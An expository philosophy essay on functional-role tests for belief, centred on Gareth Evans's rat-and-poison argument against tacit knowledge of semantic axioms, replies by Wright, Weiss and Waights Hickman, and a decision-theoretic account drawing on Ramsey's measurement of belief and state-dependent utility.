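# Functional-role tests for belief in people, animals and machines

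## Belief, desire and functional role

A rat that falls ill after eating a food avoids that food afterwards. A person who believes that the food is poisonous will usually avoid it too, but her belief can also lead to many other actions, such as warning a neighbour. Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, argued that the two cases differ in kind, because the person has a belief and the rat has only a disposition to avoid the food.

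Functional-role tests for belief rest on contrasts of this sort. A researcher decides whether a state is a belief by looking at what causes it and what it causes. It does not matter whether the state is in nerve cells or silicon. Philosophers and psychologists have applied such tests to people, animals and, more recently, language models, computer programs that produce text in reply to text.

### Belief, content and desire

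Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that "I believe that" in everyday English often signals a conviction close to faith, or a doubt. In philosophy, to believe something is simply to take it to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. A belief can be true or false, and it guides action and further thought.

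The content of a belief is what the person believes. Philosophers generally take this content to be a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to one proposition. A cook may fear that the mushrooms are poisonous, while her rival hopes they are and her guest believes they are. Belief, hope, fear and similar states are therefore usually called "propositional attitudes".

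Philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates, not only cravings. They standardly distinguish it from belief by direction of fit. As PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains, beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires are supposed to get the world to match them. If the mushrooms are unsafe, someone who believes they are safe has made a mistake, but someone who only wants them to be safe has not made that kind of mistake.

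Beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination. Mandelbaum and Ballarini give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she didn't think there was beer in the fridge, her desire would give her no reason to go there rather than anywhere else, and if she didn't want a beer, her belief would give her no reason to get one.

This point seriously weakened logical behaviourism, the mid-twentieth-century theory that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person tends to behave. On this theory, believing that it will rain is roughly a tendency to take an umbrella. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both attacked the theory in 1957, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the problem with the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but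 takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A behaviourist can try to repair the definition by adding "if he wants to stay dry and thinks that an umbrella will help", but this brings back a desire and a further belief, which the definition was meant to do without.

The functional roles of belief and desire depend on each other. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (Pettit 1998) starts from an account on which a person who believes that p is disposed to act in ways that would, other things being equal, best satisfy her desires if p were true. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* gives Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which a person who desires that p is apt to do whatever would help to make p true if her beliefs were correct.

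Defining belief and desire in terms of each other looks circular. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to avoid the circle, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. The theorist writes down the general truths that link mental states to one another, to what happens to the body and to behaviour, and joins them into one long sentence. She then replaces every mental word with a variable and claims only that there are states which fit the pattern. In a toy version, there are states x and y such that dark clouds tend to cause x, past soakings tend to cause y, and x and y together, but neither alone, tend to make a person take an umbrella. That sentence contains no mental words, but x plays the role of a belief about rain and y plays the role of a desire to stay dry. A full version would need much more, since taking the umbrella also depends on a belief about what umbrellas do, but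 the toy shows how to define belief and desire together when defining either one first would fail.

Some philosophers deny that motivation always requires a desire. Judging that something is good may dispose a person to act much as a desire does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire treats this similarity as a difficulty for theories that define desire in terms of action. The dispute doesn't affect the poison example, because what a person does about a poisonous food depends on her aims, whether or not "desire" is the best name for them.

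### What a functional role is

The functional role of a state is what typically causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Functionalists hold that this role makes a mental state the kind of state it is. A hard drive is also defined by its role, unlike a cube, which is defined by its shape. A hard drive can be plastic or steel and can work by magnetic tape or by laser, so long as it takes in and returns information in the right way when a computer prompts it. Pain is the standard mental example. Bodily injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause wincing, anxiety and a desire for it to stop. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play that role. If something else played it in a Martian, a functionalist would say that the Martian was in pain too.

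Functionalists are often vague about which causal relations make a state a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), four come up most often, and the poisonous food illustrates them. A person who looks at a red tin of food in good light will typically come to believe that the tin is red. If she already believes that everything in red tins is poisonous, and reflects on this, she will typically conclude that the food is poisonous. If she also wants to save the dog and believes that moving the tin would save it, she will typically form an intention to move the tin. If someone sincerely asks her about the food and she has no reason to hide her opinion, she will say that it is poisonous. Mandelbaum and Ballarini sort such relations into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on how a belief interacts with other mental states.

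A state can easily have some functional role. The rat's state has one too, because illness after a meal causes it and it causes the rat to avoid the food. Evans therefore required beliefs to have a particular, fairly demanding role, which he described in two parts, here called the many-projects condition and the mediation condition.

- **Many-projects condition:** a belief must be able to serve many different desires and projects of its owner.
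- **Mediation condition:** the effect of a belief on any of those projects depends on what else its owner believes.

Both conditions concern a belief's effects. They also make it hard to have just one belief, since a single belief would have no others through which to produce those effects. Restating Evans's argument in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) drew the consequence that crediting someone with a belief makes sense only as part of crediting her with a whole system of beliefs.

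Functionalists disagree about where a description of the role should come from. Some take it from common sense, and others from whatever laws psychologists discover. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that the second group has been friendlier to the idea of a science of belief. Evans sided with common sense. He asked whether a state is of the same kind as the states people ordinarily call beliefs, and he argued from examples, not experiments. A psychologist could therefore reply that human beliefs, once measured, are less orderly than Evans supposed.

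### Three theories of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have certain dispositions. Someone who believes that the food is poisonous tends to agree when others say so, to plan on the assumption that it is, and to show surprise if a child eats it and thrives. On this view, what is inside her head matters only because it supports these dispositions. Suppose that an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a competent tax lawyer. A dispositionalist can say that he believes tax returns are due in April without knowing anything about his insides. Older versions of the theory ran into the same trouble as behaviourism, so most recent dispositionalists freely mention other beliefs and desires when they describe the dispositions. Many also include private dispositions, such as a tendency to feel surprise or to say something silently to oneself.

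Interpretationists also look to patterns of behaviour, but they define belief by how an outside observer would make sense of those patterns. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first uses physics, for example to predict the arc of a diver's fall. The second relies on what a thing's parts are for, for example to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. In the third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the thing is rational, credits it with beliefs and desires, and works out what it will do given those. If a woman boards up her windows, buys tinned food and telephones her relatives, the belief that a hurricane is coming connects these actions in a way that physics would not. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that this stance captures well. Donald Davidson held a related view, centred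 on the task of interpreting a stranger's unknown language. Both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. Critics worry that interpretationism counts some rather simple machines as believers.

Representationalists think that a believer has something inside her that stands for what she believes. On Jerry Fodor's version, it is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and she believes what the sentence expresses if it plays the right part in her reasoning and planning. Other representationalists prefer inner maps to inner sentences. Fred Dretske started with simpler systems whose function is to keep track of their surroundings. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that steer them into deep water, away from surface oxygen that is toxic to them. Dretske would not say such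 a bacterium has beliefs, because he thought belief required a set of tracking systems that work together to guide behaviour and are acquired partly through learning. A familiar difficulty for representationalists is that people seem to believe endless things, such as that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and so on, and nobody can have stored each of these separately.

Evans's conditions are compatible with each of these theories. A dispositionalist can read them as a description of how varied the dispositions must be, an interpretationist as a guide to when it is useful to attribute beliefs, and a representationalist as an account of "the right part". But the theories affect what counts as evidence. Rudolfo's conduct would be enough for a dispositionalist, while a representationalist would treat it as a sign, perhaps a misleading one, of something inside him. Evans thought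 the difference between the rat and the person pointed to different underlying mechanisms. Dretske thought that disputes about exactly how rich a creature's inner states must be to count as beliefs were largely about words. If he is right, a test for belief may still mark a real difference between two creatures, but where exactly it draws the line matters less than Evans thought.

### Belief and knowledge

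A test for belief also bears on knowledge. On the traditional analysis, a person knows that Seoul is the capital of Korea if she believes it, it is true, and her belief is justified. Edmund Gettier criticized this analysis in 1963, but most philosophers who have tried to repair it still require belief for knowledge. On this view, a state that fails the test for belief cannot be knowledge either. This result was useful to Evans, because his real target was the claim that speakers know the rules that give their sentences meaning, even though they can't state them.

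Colin Radford (1966) and Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) argued against the standard view that knowledge requires belief. If they are right, a state might fail Evans's test and still be knowledge, and anyone denying that it was knowledge would need another argument.

Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. The second is hard to understand as a kind of belief, unless cyclists hold many beliefs about minute details of balance that they have never noticed. Showing that a state fails the test for belief therefore does not show that its owner lacks a skill.

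### Being a belief, having a content, being conscious

Discussions of animals and machines often confuse three questions: whether a state is a belief, what its content is, and whether the animal or machine is conscious. Evans's conditions address the first question.

One can be sure that someone has a belief but unsure how to state its content. A small child who repeats that "Daddy is a doctor" at first has little idea of what a doctor is, and some years later has the ordinary adult belief. Stalnaker, who discussed the case, thought it best to say that at some point in between, the child half believes it. Theories can also disagree about the content of adults' beliefs about arithmetic without casting doubt on whether adults have such beliefs. If the content of a belief is the set of possible situations in which it would be true, then the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and the belief that the cosine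 of 0 is 1 have the same content, since both are true in every possible situation. Most philosophers find that absurd. The simple behavioural account that Pettit describes has a related result, that everyone believes every necessary truth, and Pettit goes on to look for a richer notion of belief.

Similarly, belief and consciousness can occur without each other. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call a belief "occurrent" while it is before the mind and "standing" or "dispositional" the rest of the time, and nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing at any given moment. Conversely, a rat might feel sick at the smell of a food without believing anything about the food. Declan Smithies, however, argues that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel conviction. On that view, a creature that could not feel anything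 could not believe anything, no matter how many projects its inner states served.

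## Gareth Evans's argument: the rat, the poison and tacit knowledge

Evans discusses the rat in only a few paragraphs of his paper. Most of the paper is about language, because he was replying to Crispin Wright, who had asked what philosophers are doing when they write a theory of meaning for a language such as English.

A theory of this kind starts from a limited number of axioms, which are basic statements about what individual words mean and how they combine. One can work out what each sentence of the language means from these axioms. Ordinary speakers have never seen such a theory and could not write one, but some philosophers held that speakers know its axioms implicitly and use them without noticing whenever they understand a sentence. If so, a child who has learned English believes many propositions that only a logician could state.

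Wright doubted that the theory needed to mention words at all. If the aim is only to say what each English sentence means, and the theorist may use English to say it, a single pattern will do: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and "Grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green. It doesn't help the theorist that speakers behave as if they were following his theory, because they also behave as if they were following any other theory that gives the same meanings to the same sentences. That left the idea that speakers unconsciously use the information in the axioms, which Wright found obscure. Evans tried to show that there can be good reason to prefer a theory that mentions words, even if nobody believes its axioms.

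### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. He compared two theories of what the sentences mean.

The first theory is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example, Fa is true if and only if John is bald, Fb is true if and only if Harry is bald, and Ga is true if and only if John is happy. The second theory is compositional and has only 21 axioms. Ten are for the names, such as the axiom that a denotes John. Ten are for the predicates, such as the axiom that F applies to a thing if and only if it is bald. The last is that a sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to whatever the name denotes. Together with this last axiom, the axioms for a and F imply that Fa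 is true if and only if John is bald. The other 99 axioms of the first theory follow in the same way.

The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so asking speakers what the sentences mean can't favour either theory. Evans proposed that they differ over what goes on inside the speaker. Someone tacitly knows the list if she has 100 separate dispositions, each for understanding one sentence correctly. Tacit knowledge of the compositional theory requires 20 dispositions, one for each word, which she only ever exercises in pairs.

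Evans therefore had to define tacit knowledge about names and tacit knowledge about predicates in terms of each other. Suppose a speaker tacitly knows that a predicate Φ applies to exactly the things that are ψ. If she also tacitly knows that the name a denotes John, then on hearing Φa she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is ψ. Tacit knowledge about the name a is a disposition to make such judgments that covers every predicate. Tacit knowledge about a predicate is likewise a disposition that covers every name.

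Evans used "disposition" to mean a single inner state that helps to cause all the responses in question. A regular pattern of response is not enough, since speakers who fit either theory would show the same pattern. On the compositional theory, two such states help to cause the speaker's understanding of each sentence, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences. On the list theory, no two sentences share such a state.

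Evidence can reveal this difference. Suppose a learner who already understands the 25 sentences that use the names a to e and the predicates F to J meets a new name, f, in the sentences Ff and Gf, in circumstances that make their meaning plain. The compositional theory predicts that she will then understand Hf, If and Jf, which she has never heard, and no other new sentences. If she does, anyone who favoured the list would need a special assumption to explain why she gained those three. Similarly, if a brain injury that stops someone understanding one sentence containing a also stops her understanding all the others containing a, her understanding of them probably depended on a common state. Evans also mentioned psychological tests of how listeners divide up what they hear, and he thought that a full account of the nervous system would settle the matter.

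Wright agreed that such findings would be significant, but he didn't think they supported axioms about words. A theorist could keep the list and add a separate causal claim that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing the name a. Wright also noticed that the compositional theory has 21 axioms while Evans's speaker has only 20 states, because anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly. Nothing in the speaker corresponds to the twenty-first axiom, though the theory would be useless without it. These are serious problems for Evans's account of what tacit knowledge is, but his argument that it isn't belief is separate, and Wright suspected it was decisive.

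### Why tacit knowledge is not belief

Tacit knowledge resembles belief in two ways. Someone who tacitly knows that a denotes John does and thinks some of what a person who believed it would. She also acquired this state by hearing people use the name, the sort of experience that might lead a rational person to believe that a denotes John. Evans replied that a rat that has learned to avoid a food resembles a believer in both ways too. Avoiding the food is one of the things a person who thought it poisonous would do, and the rat learned to avoid it from an experience that would have given a person some reason to think it poisonous.

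The rat's supposed belief shows itself only in not eating. A man who believes that a food is poisonous can keep somebody else from eating it, feed it to an enemy or kill himself with it. What he does depends on what he wants and what else he believes. If he thinks that small doses of a poison make a person immune, he may do what the rat never does and eat a little of the food every day, partly because he believes it is poisonous.

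Evans drew the many-projects and mediation conditions from these examples and held that both are essential to belief. He wrote that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects", with its influence on any of them "mediated by other beliefs". The examples of the enemy and the small doses show how the conditions differ. A man who would normally warn others about the food may serve it to an enemy, though his belief about the food hasn't changed. The man who takes small doses may still want only to stay alive, but a new belief about immunity leads him to eat a little of the food he would otherwise avoid.

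Evans pointed to another difference, which is that people sometimes fail to use what they believe. A man who wants to kill his enemy, and knows of no other way to do it, may fail to give him the poisonous food because the idea doesn't occur to him or he forgets when the moment comes. He still believes the food is poisonous. Evans thought it made no sense to explain a speaker's mistakes in this way, as if she had the axiom for a word all along but didn't think of it in time.

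Evans concluded that speakers do not believe the axioms. They use their tacit knowledge only to speak and understand the language, and it is "not even potentially" available for anything else. It is also "inferentially insulated" from their beliefs, so it cannot combine with them to produce new ones. Stephen Stich had already used this feature to distinguish what he called subdoxastic states from beliefs. Speakers also do not need the concepts that a theorist uses to describe their tacit knowledge. By contrast, Evans held that anyone who believes that one food is poisonous must be able to think the same of other things, a requirement now known as the Generality Constraint.

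Taken literally, Evans's claim that a tacit state cannot yield further beliefs, even by interacting with other tacit states, is too strong. In his own toy language, the state for a and the state for F together lead the speaker to judge that Fa is true if and only if John is bald. Wright put the point more carefully. He accepted that the belief a speaker forms about a sentence depends on which other axioms she tacitly knows, but he could find no role for her desires.

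### Wright's question about desire

Wright denies that the rat has a belief because the belief would explain nothing. The only desire anyone would attribute to the rat here is to avoid distress, and with that desire alone, a belief that the food is poisonous could lead only to avoiding it. Saying that the rat has the belief therefore adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and that it now avoids the food. Wright then imagines a rat that moves some of the food to an aggressor's feeding place, keeps its young away from it and puts a little in an experimenter's tea. Past illness and present avoidance would not explain this behaviour, so there would be some point in asking what the animal believed and wanted. Experiments would be needed to show whether real rats are as limited as the rat in the first example.

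Wright's reason does not establish the difference in mechanism that Evans suspected. A representationalist could answer that the rat may have an inner sentence meaning that the food is poisonous, even though the rat only ever uses that sentence in one way. Wright has shown that the rat's avoidance is no evidence for such a sentence, since a simpler description covers everything the rat does, but he has not proved that the sentence is absent.

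He thought that semantic axioms were in an even worse position. We can at least describe what the rat would have to do to count as a believer. In the semantic case, a speaker who supposedly believes that a denotes John hears Fa and forms the belief that it is true if and only if John is bald. Which desire made her use her belief about the name in this way, and what would she have done with it if she had wanted something else? Wright wrote that the question "draws a complete blank".

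Knowledge of what a whole sentence means can serve different purposes. Depending on what she wants, a speaker who knows that Fa means that John is bald can use this knowledge to inform someone or to lie, and sometimes her best course is to say nothing. Whatever she decides, the state for the name a seems to play the same role as before, which is to help determine what the sentence means.

Wright considered whether a defender of implicit knowledge might do better to appeal to intentions instead of beliefs, and say that speakers implicitly intend to conform to the axioms. An intention can lead to varied behaviour, though it can look less versatile than a belief because a person carries out the intention to avoid a food simply by avoiding it. People change their methods when circumstances change, and they sometimes try to carry out an intention and fail, in some cases because they are mistaken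 about how to do it. Wright couldn't see how to apply any of this to a semantic axiom.

He preferred to compare speakers with homing pigeons. One could write a theory for calculating, from what a pigeon senses at an unfamiliar place, which way it should fly. The theory might correctly describe how the bird's nervous system processes information, but nobody would be tempted to say that the pigeon believed it.

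### What the test counts

"Many distinct projects" could mean several things, but Evans's phrase "not even potentially" shows that the test concerns what a creature would do, rather than only what it has done. A woman may avoid a certain berry for forty years because she believes it is poisonous, and do nothing else about it. Her record then looks just like the rat's. She has a belief if wanting to poison someone, or learning that cooking makes the berry safe, would change how she acts.

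The potential must belong to the believer as she is now, though. Wright's tea-poisoning rat might have a belief about the food, but that doesn't mean the ordinary rat has one. Almost any state would count as a belief if we were allowed to imagine a cleverer creature that had it. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, applies a similar restriction to people. Someone may be unable to see how two of her mathematical beliefs bear on each other, however much she is taught. Her teacher could connect them, but that doesn't seem relevant to whether she holds them.

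The condition also requires a state to serve different desires, not just produce different movements. A rat can avoid a food by turning away from it, backing off or pushing the dish aside, but all of these serve the same aim. Producing many different results is not enough either. The state for "a" in the toy language contributes to ten different judgements, and a similar state in English would contribute to indefinitely many. As Waights Hickman says in explaining Wright's argument, these are all beliefs of one kind, about what sentences mean. Conversely, a person can make the same movement for different reasons. Someone might hand over a plate of poisoned food to kill a dinner guest, or to help a person who has asked for something to kill mice.

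To apply the test, one keeps the state fixed, changes what its owner wants or what else she believes, and asks whether her behaviour would change accordingly.

John Campbell objected in 1982 that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of Dickens's *Bleak House*, seems to serve very few projects. If such knowledge still counts as belief, serving few projects can hardly disqualify the speaker's knowledge of what words mean.

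Wright replied in a footnote that what matters is whether the behaviour varies with the person's other beliefs and desires, and that in this sense knowledge of a single novel's plot does serve many projects. A woman who knows that Lady Dedlock is Esther's mother can use this to pass an examination or to spoil the book for her brother. If she would rather he enjoyed it, she will keep quiet, and if she is betting against him in a literary quiz, she may tell him that Esther's mother is somebody else.

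This is a good reply, but almost everything the woman does with her knowledge involves saying it, denying it or withholding it. Wright used examples of this kind (lying, assent, silence and sarcastic denial) to show that a semantic axiom also becomes versatile once a person knows it explicitly. A linguist who can state the axiom for a word can lie about it in a lecture, but the same information in an ordinary speaker fails the test. This suggests that the test may really be about whether a person can put something into words.

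### Whether only explicit states can be versatile

Jonathan Knowles and Bernhard Weiss raised this point against Evans. In *Knowledge of Meaning*, Weiss (2004) argued that speakers have implicit knowledge of what words mean. He used "implicit" for a genuine propositional attitude that its owner may be unable to articulate, and "tacit" for a state that carries information but isn't such an attitude. Waights Hickman reads both Knowles and Weiss as replying that it is only because a state is explicit that it can serve any project, so it is unfair to expect the same versatility from a state that its owner can't articulate or bring to mind.

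Weiss gave the example of a chess player who knows how best to force checkmate with two bishops. She will show this knowledge only when she is trying to checkmate an opponent, because that is what the knowledge is for. Knowles, writing in 2000, thought there was a straightforward reason why speakers' knowledge of grammar does not combine with their other beliefs: this knowledge is deeply inaccessible to consciousness.

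Rattan (2002), in *Tacit knowledge of grammar*, replied to Knowles that being unconscious does not stop a belief from combining with other beliefs. A man may not realize that he thinks women are oversensitive, yet the belief may lead him to suspect that a particular woman's complaint is exaggerated. If ordinary unconscious beliefs combine with other beliefs and tacit knowledge does not, something besides lack of consciousness must account for the difference. Rattan also argued that requirements like Evans's are part of what it is to have a belief, because they reflect the rationality that explanations by belief rely on. If that is right, grammatical knowledge still fails the test for belief, even if Knowles has explained why.

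A thought experiment from another 1986 essay by Wright, which Waights Hickman quotes, also counts against tying versatility to words. In it, small children learn chess long before they can talk, and some come to play well, responding in subtle and inventive ways to positions they have never met. Wright found it hard to see how they could do this without inferring from the rules about how the pieces move. Waights Hickman adds that such children would change their own play when it broke the rules and would object to illegal moves by others.

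These children could not state any of the rules. But a child who wanted her little brother to win could use her grasp of the rules to lose on purpose, and a bored child could use it to end the game quickly. The example is imaginary, so it shows only that an unstated belief could be versatile, not that any is. That is still enough to answer the objection that the test merely checks for explicit knowledge. Being able to state a belief greatly expands what one can do with it, but a belief can respond to different desires even if its holder can't state it.

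### Whether knowledge of word meanings passes the test

Waights Hickman accepts Evans's test and argues that speakers' knowledge of meaning passes it. On her view, this knowledge is often implicit, so speakers may be unable to state it, but it can still be one of their reasons for speaking as they do. If she is right, this answers Wright's question about desire.

Weiss had already described a case in which a speaker's purposes involve the meaning of a single word. Someone says "the apple is red" to teach a learner the word "red". If the only objects around were red discs and blue squares, the speaker would do better to choose another example, since the learner might take "red" to mean circular. To see this, she must rely on a belief about the word, because knowing what the whole sentence means is not enough. Waights Hickman thinks that such cases prove little by themselves, because the speaker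 is talking about language. A critic could accept that people use beliefs about words when words are the topic but deny that they do so otherwise.

Her own examples therefore concern ordinary conversation. David and Natalia, who both speak English and Spanish, are sitting with two friends who speak only English. David wants to arrange a trip to buy one of the friends a surprise present. Speaking only Spanish would be rude and would give the secret away, so he suggests to Natalia in English that they go to the market and look for a *regalo*. His knowledge that *regalo* means gift helps him only because he also believes that Natalia knows the word and the others don't, and because he wants to keep the secret without offending anyone. If he had wanted everyone to understand, the same knowledge would have given him a reason to avoid the word.

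Speakers make similar choices within one language. A speaker may say "rebarbative" to impress her listeners, or "off-putting" to make sure they follow her. A professor may call his students "young women" because he thinks "girls" would sound disrespectful. In each case the speaker uses both knowledge of what words mean and beliefs about the audience to choose a word, and a different aim would lead to a different choice.

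These examples satisfy both of Evans's conditions, but a defender of Evans could answer that they involve explicit knowledge. David can say what *regalo* means, and Wright had already allowed that explicit knowledge of an axiom would be versatile. Cases in which speakers rely on principles they can't state are harder for Evans. "John saw the man with binoculars" may mean that John used the binoculars or that the man was carrying them. "Young boys and girls like cats" doesn't settle whether the girls are young too. A speaker who notices the ambiguity can pause or stress a word to steer her listener towards the meaning she intends. Few speakers could state the principles that make the grouping of the words matter, but Waights Hickman argues that speakers deliberately exploit these principles.

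Here too, Evans's defender can reply that the speaker may simply know that the sentence will mean one thing if she pauses in one place and another if she doesn't. This is knowledge about whole utterances, which everybody agrees can serve many projects. Her tacit states would then supply the two meanings, and her desires would only determine which one she expresses. Jennifer Hornsby goes further, holding that fluent speakers just voice their thoughts, and hear the meaning in other people's words, without relying on any knowledge of what the words mean.

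Waights Hickman considers a reply of this sort using the sentence "There's a bug in the room". On this reply, an unconscious mechanism may supply the listener with two complete meanings, from which she picks the likelier one. But a puzzled listener may ask whether the speaker means an insect or a listening device. The answer tells her what the sentence means, and she can give the meaning of "bug" as her reason for taking it that way. Nothing like this should be possible for a tacit state in Evans's sense.

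This is persuasive about words such as "bug" and *regalo*, but less so about the principles for combining them. Waights Hickman thinks that the listener's question presupposes a grasp of how "bug" contributes to the sentence, but a mechanism could supply this grasp without the listener having any belief about it. No ordinary listener asks which rule of combination the speaker has in mind. Waights Hickman admits that her cases cannot show that speakers have access to every semantic fact, and she allows that some semantic knowledge may be tacit.

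She also concedes that implicit knowledge of meaning is useful only for speaking and understanding, and in her doctoral thesis, *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, she describes it as "earmarked" for this practice. Evans took this restriction as a sign that the knowledge serves a single project. But keeping a secret, impressing an audience and sparing someone's feelings are different projects, even if a person pursues them all by talking. If the test counts the different desires that the knowledge serves, Evans was wrong about much of what speakers know about individual words, though he may still be right about the rules they use to combine words.

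## Why a change of desire separates a belief from a fixed response

Evans supported the many-projects condition with examples, not a calculation. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can explain why the examples work. Research on programs that learn from rewards offers two simple mechanisms, only one of which responds at once when the desires of the system using it change. Both parts of this account reconstruct Evans's idea and go beyond what he wrote.

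### What one refusal shows

Suppose that a neighbour offers a woman a meal that may be poisonous. If refusing counts as 0, a safe meal is worth 1 to her and death is worth −100. Let p be her degree of belief that the food is poisonous, from 0 if she is sure it is safe to 1 if she is sure it is not. The expected value of eating is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

She does better to refuse if this is below 0, which happens when p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. If she refuses, an observer who knows how much she values the meal and her life learns only that p is above 1/101. She may be almost certain that the food is poisonous, or she may think the risk is small but not want to take it.

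An observer who doesn't know her values learns even less. If death were worth −10,000 to her, a one in 5,000 suspicion of poison would be enough to make her refuse. Another woman might be certain that the food is safe but refuse it because she hates the taste and the meal is worth −1 to her. She would refuse without suspecting poison. Watching either woman refuse the same food a hundred times doesn't help, because every refusal is consistent with the same explanations. Watching Evans's rat avoid its food presents the same problem.

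Suppose the first woman has mice in her kitchen, and getting rid of them is worth 10 to her. She can put the food out as bait, which will work only if it is poisonous. The time and trouble of laying it subtract 2, so the expected value is 10p − 2. If she lays the bait, her degree of belief p must be above 0.2. On another occasion she could lay the bait only by taking up the floorboards, which would subtract 9, and she decides not to. The expected value is then 10p − 9, which is negative only if p is below 0.9. Her three choices together imply that p is between 0.2 and 0.9.

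A dislike of the taste explains why someone would refuse the meal, but not why she would use it as bait. She doesn't have to taste the food to put it on the floor, and if she were sure it was safe, she would expect the bait not to work.

A sceptic could suggest a second brute desire. Perhaps the woman just likes putting this food on the floor, and doing so is worth 5 to her. That would explain why she accepts a burden of 2 but not one of 9. By adding a new liking for each project, the sceptic can explain any list of past choices without mentioning belief. But the two explanations predict different new choices. If the mice leave, a woman who believes the food is poisonous has no more reason to lay bait, while a woman who likes putting it on the floor will carry on. If the mice get into her grain store, so that killing them is worth 50, a liking worth 5 would still not be enough to make her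 take up the floorboards, but the believer should now be willing to. For her, the value of doing so is 50p − 9, which is positive for any p above 0.18, and her earlier choice showed that p is above 0.2.

Crediting the rat with the belief that p let us predict its new behaviour, using the same belief for every project. The sceptic can always explain that behaviour by inventing another liking, but only after seeing it. This supports Wright's view that crediting the rat with a belief adds nothing if the rat uses that belief for only one purpose.

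As the mediation condition requires, the predictions also depend on her other beliefs. If she came to think that mice were immune to the bait, she would stop laying it. An experimenter who changes what a subject wants must therefore try to keep the subject's other beliefs the same.

### Ramsey's measurement of belief

The observer in these examples knew what the mice and the trouble were worth to the woman. In practice, he would have to work out both her values and her beliefs from the same choices. Frank Ramsey described a way to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability".

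Ramsey's method uses what *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls conditional prospects, such as getting one thing if it rains and another if it doesn't. The experimenter first looks for an "ethically neutral" proposition, whose truth or falsity makes no difference to the subject in itself. That a coin will land heads is a good candidate. Suppose the woman would rather be rid of her mice than have nothing change. If she doesn't care whether heads rids her of the mice and tails changes nothing, or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

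The experimenter can now use the coin to measure her desires. He sets "nothing changes" at 0 and "the mice are gone" at 10. If she is indifferent between a new kettle and a gamble that rids her of the mice on heads and changes nothing on tails, the kettle is worth 5, halfway between the two outcomes. He can measure the values of other things with further gambles on the coin.

With these values, he can measure her belief about the food. Suppose that she is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives her β if the food is poisonous and γ if it isn't. Her degree of belief that it is poisonous is

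p = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

If she is indifferent between the kettle and a gamble that rids her of the mice only if the food is poisonous, p is (5 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.5. The choice of 0 and 10 doesn't matter. For example, doubling every value and adding 3 gives (13 − 3) / (23 − 3), which is also 0.5. The method does assume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, that her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.

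Ramsey's method also assumes that there are ethically neutral propositions. A superstitious gambler may care how a coin lands even when nothing depends on it. In *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) offers a new version of Ramsey's theorem that does not need this assumption.

Ramsey's method works only if the experimenter can change the prizes while the subject's belief stays the same. Researchers have tried to do this with language models by varying the payoffs they offer. If a state produced the same response whatever the prize, the subject's choices would give no measure of it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that economists prefer inferring beliefs from preferences to asking people what they believe, partly because they want to find the beliefs that a person is ready to act on.

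### When the facts change what a prize is worth

Ramsey's method can go wrong if a prize is worth more to the subject in some circumstances than in others. Baccelli imagines a political expert who believes that a candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who inferred her opinion from her bets would wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

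Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and their best-known example comes from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to use his bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. He thinks she is equally likely to live or die. The value of money to him will be proportional to the amount if she lives, but if she dies he will become more cautious, and a sum of money will be worth only its square root.

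Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of 9, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference reverses when the prize changes, so his bets don't reveal a consistent opinion about which event is more likely, even though he has one.

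In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would give up all worldly things if his wife died. Money would then be worth less than nothing to him, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

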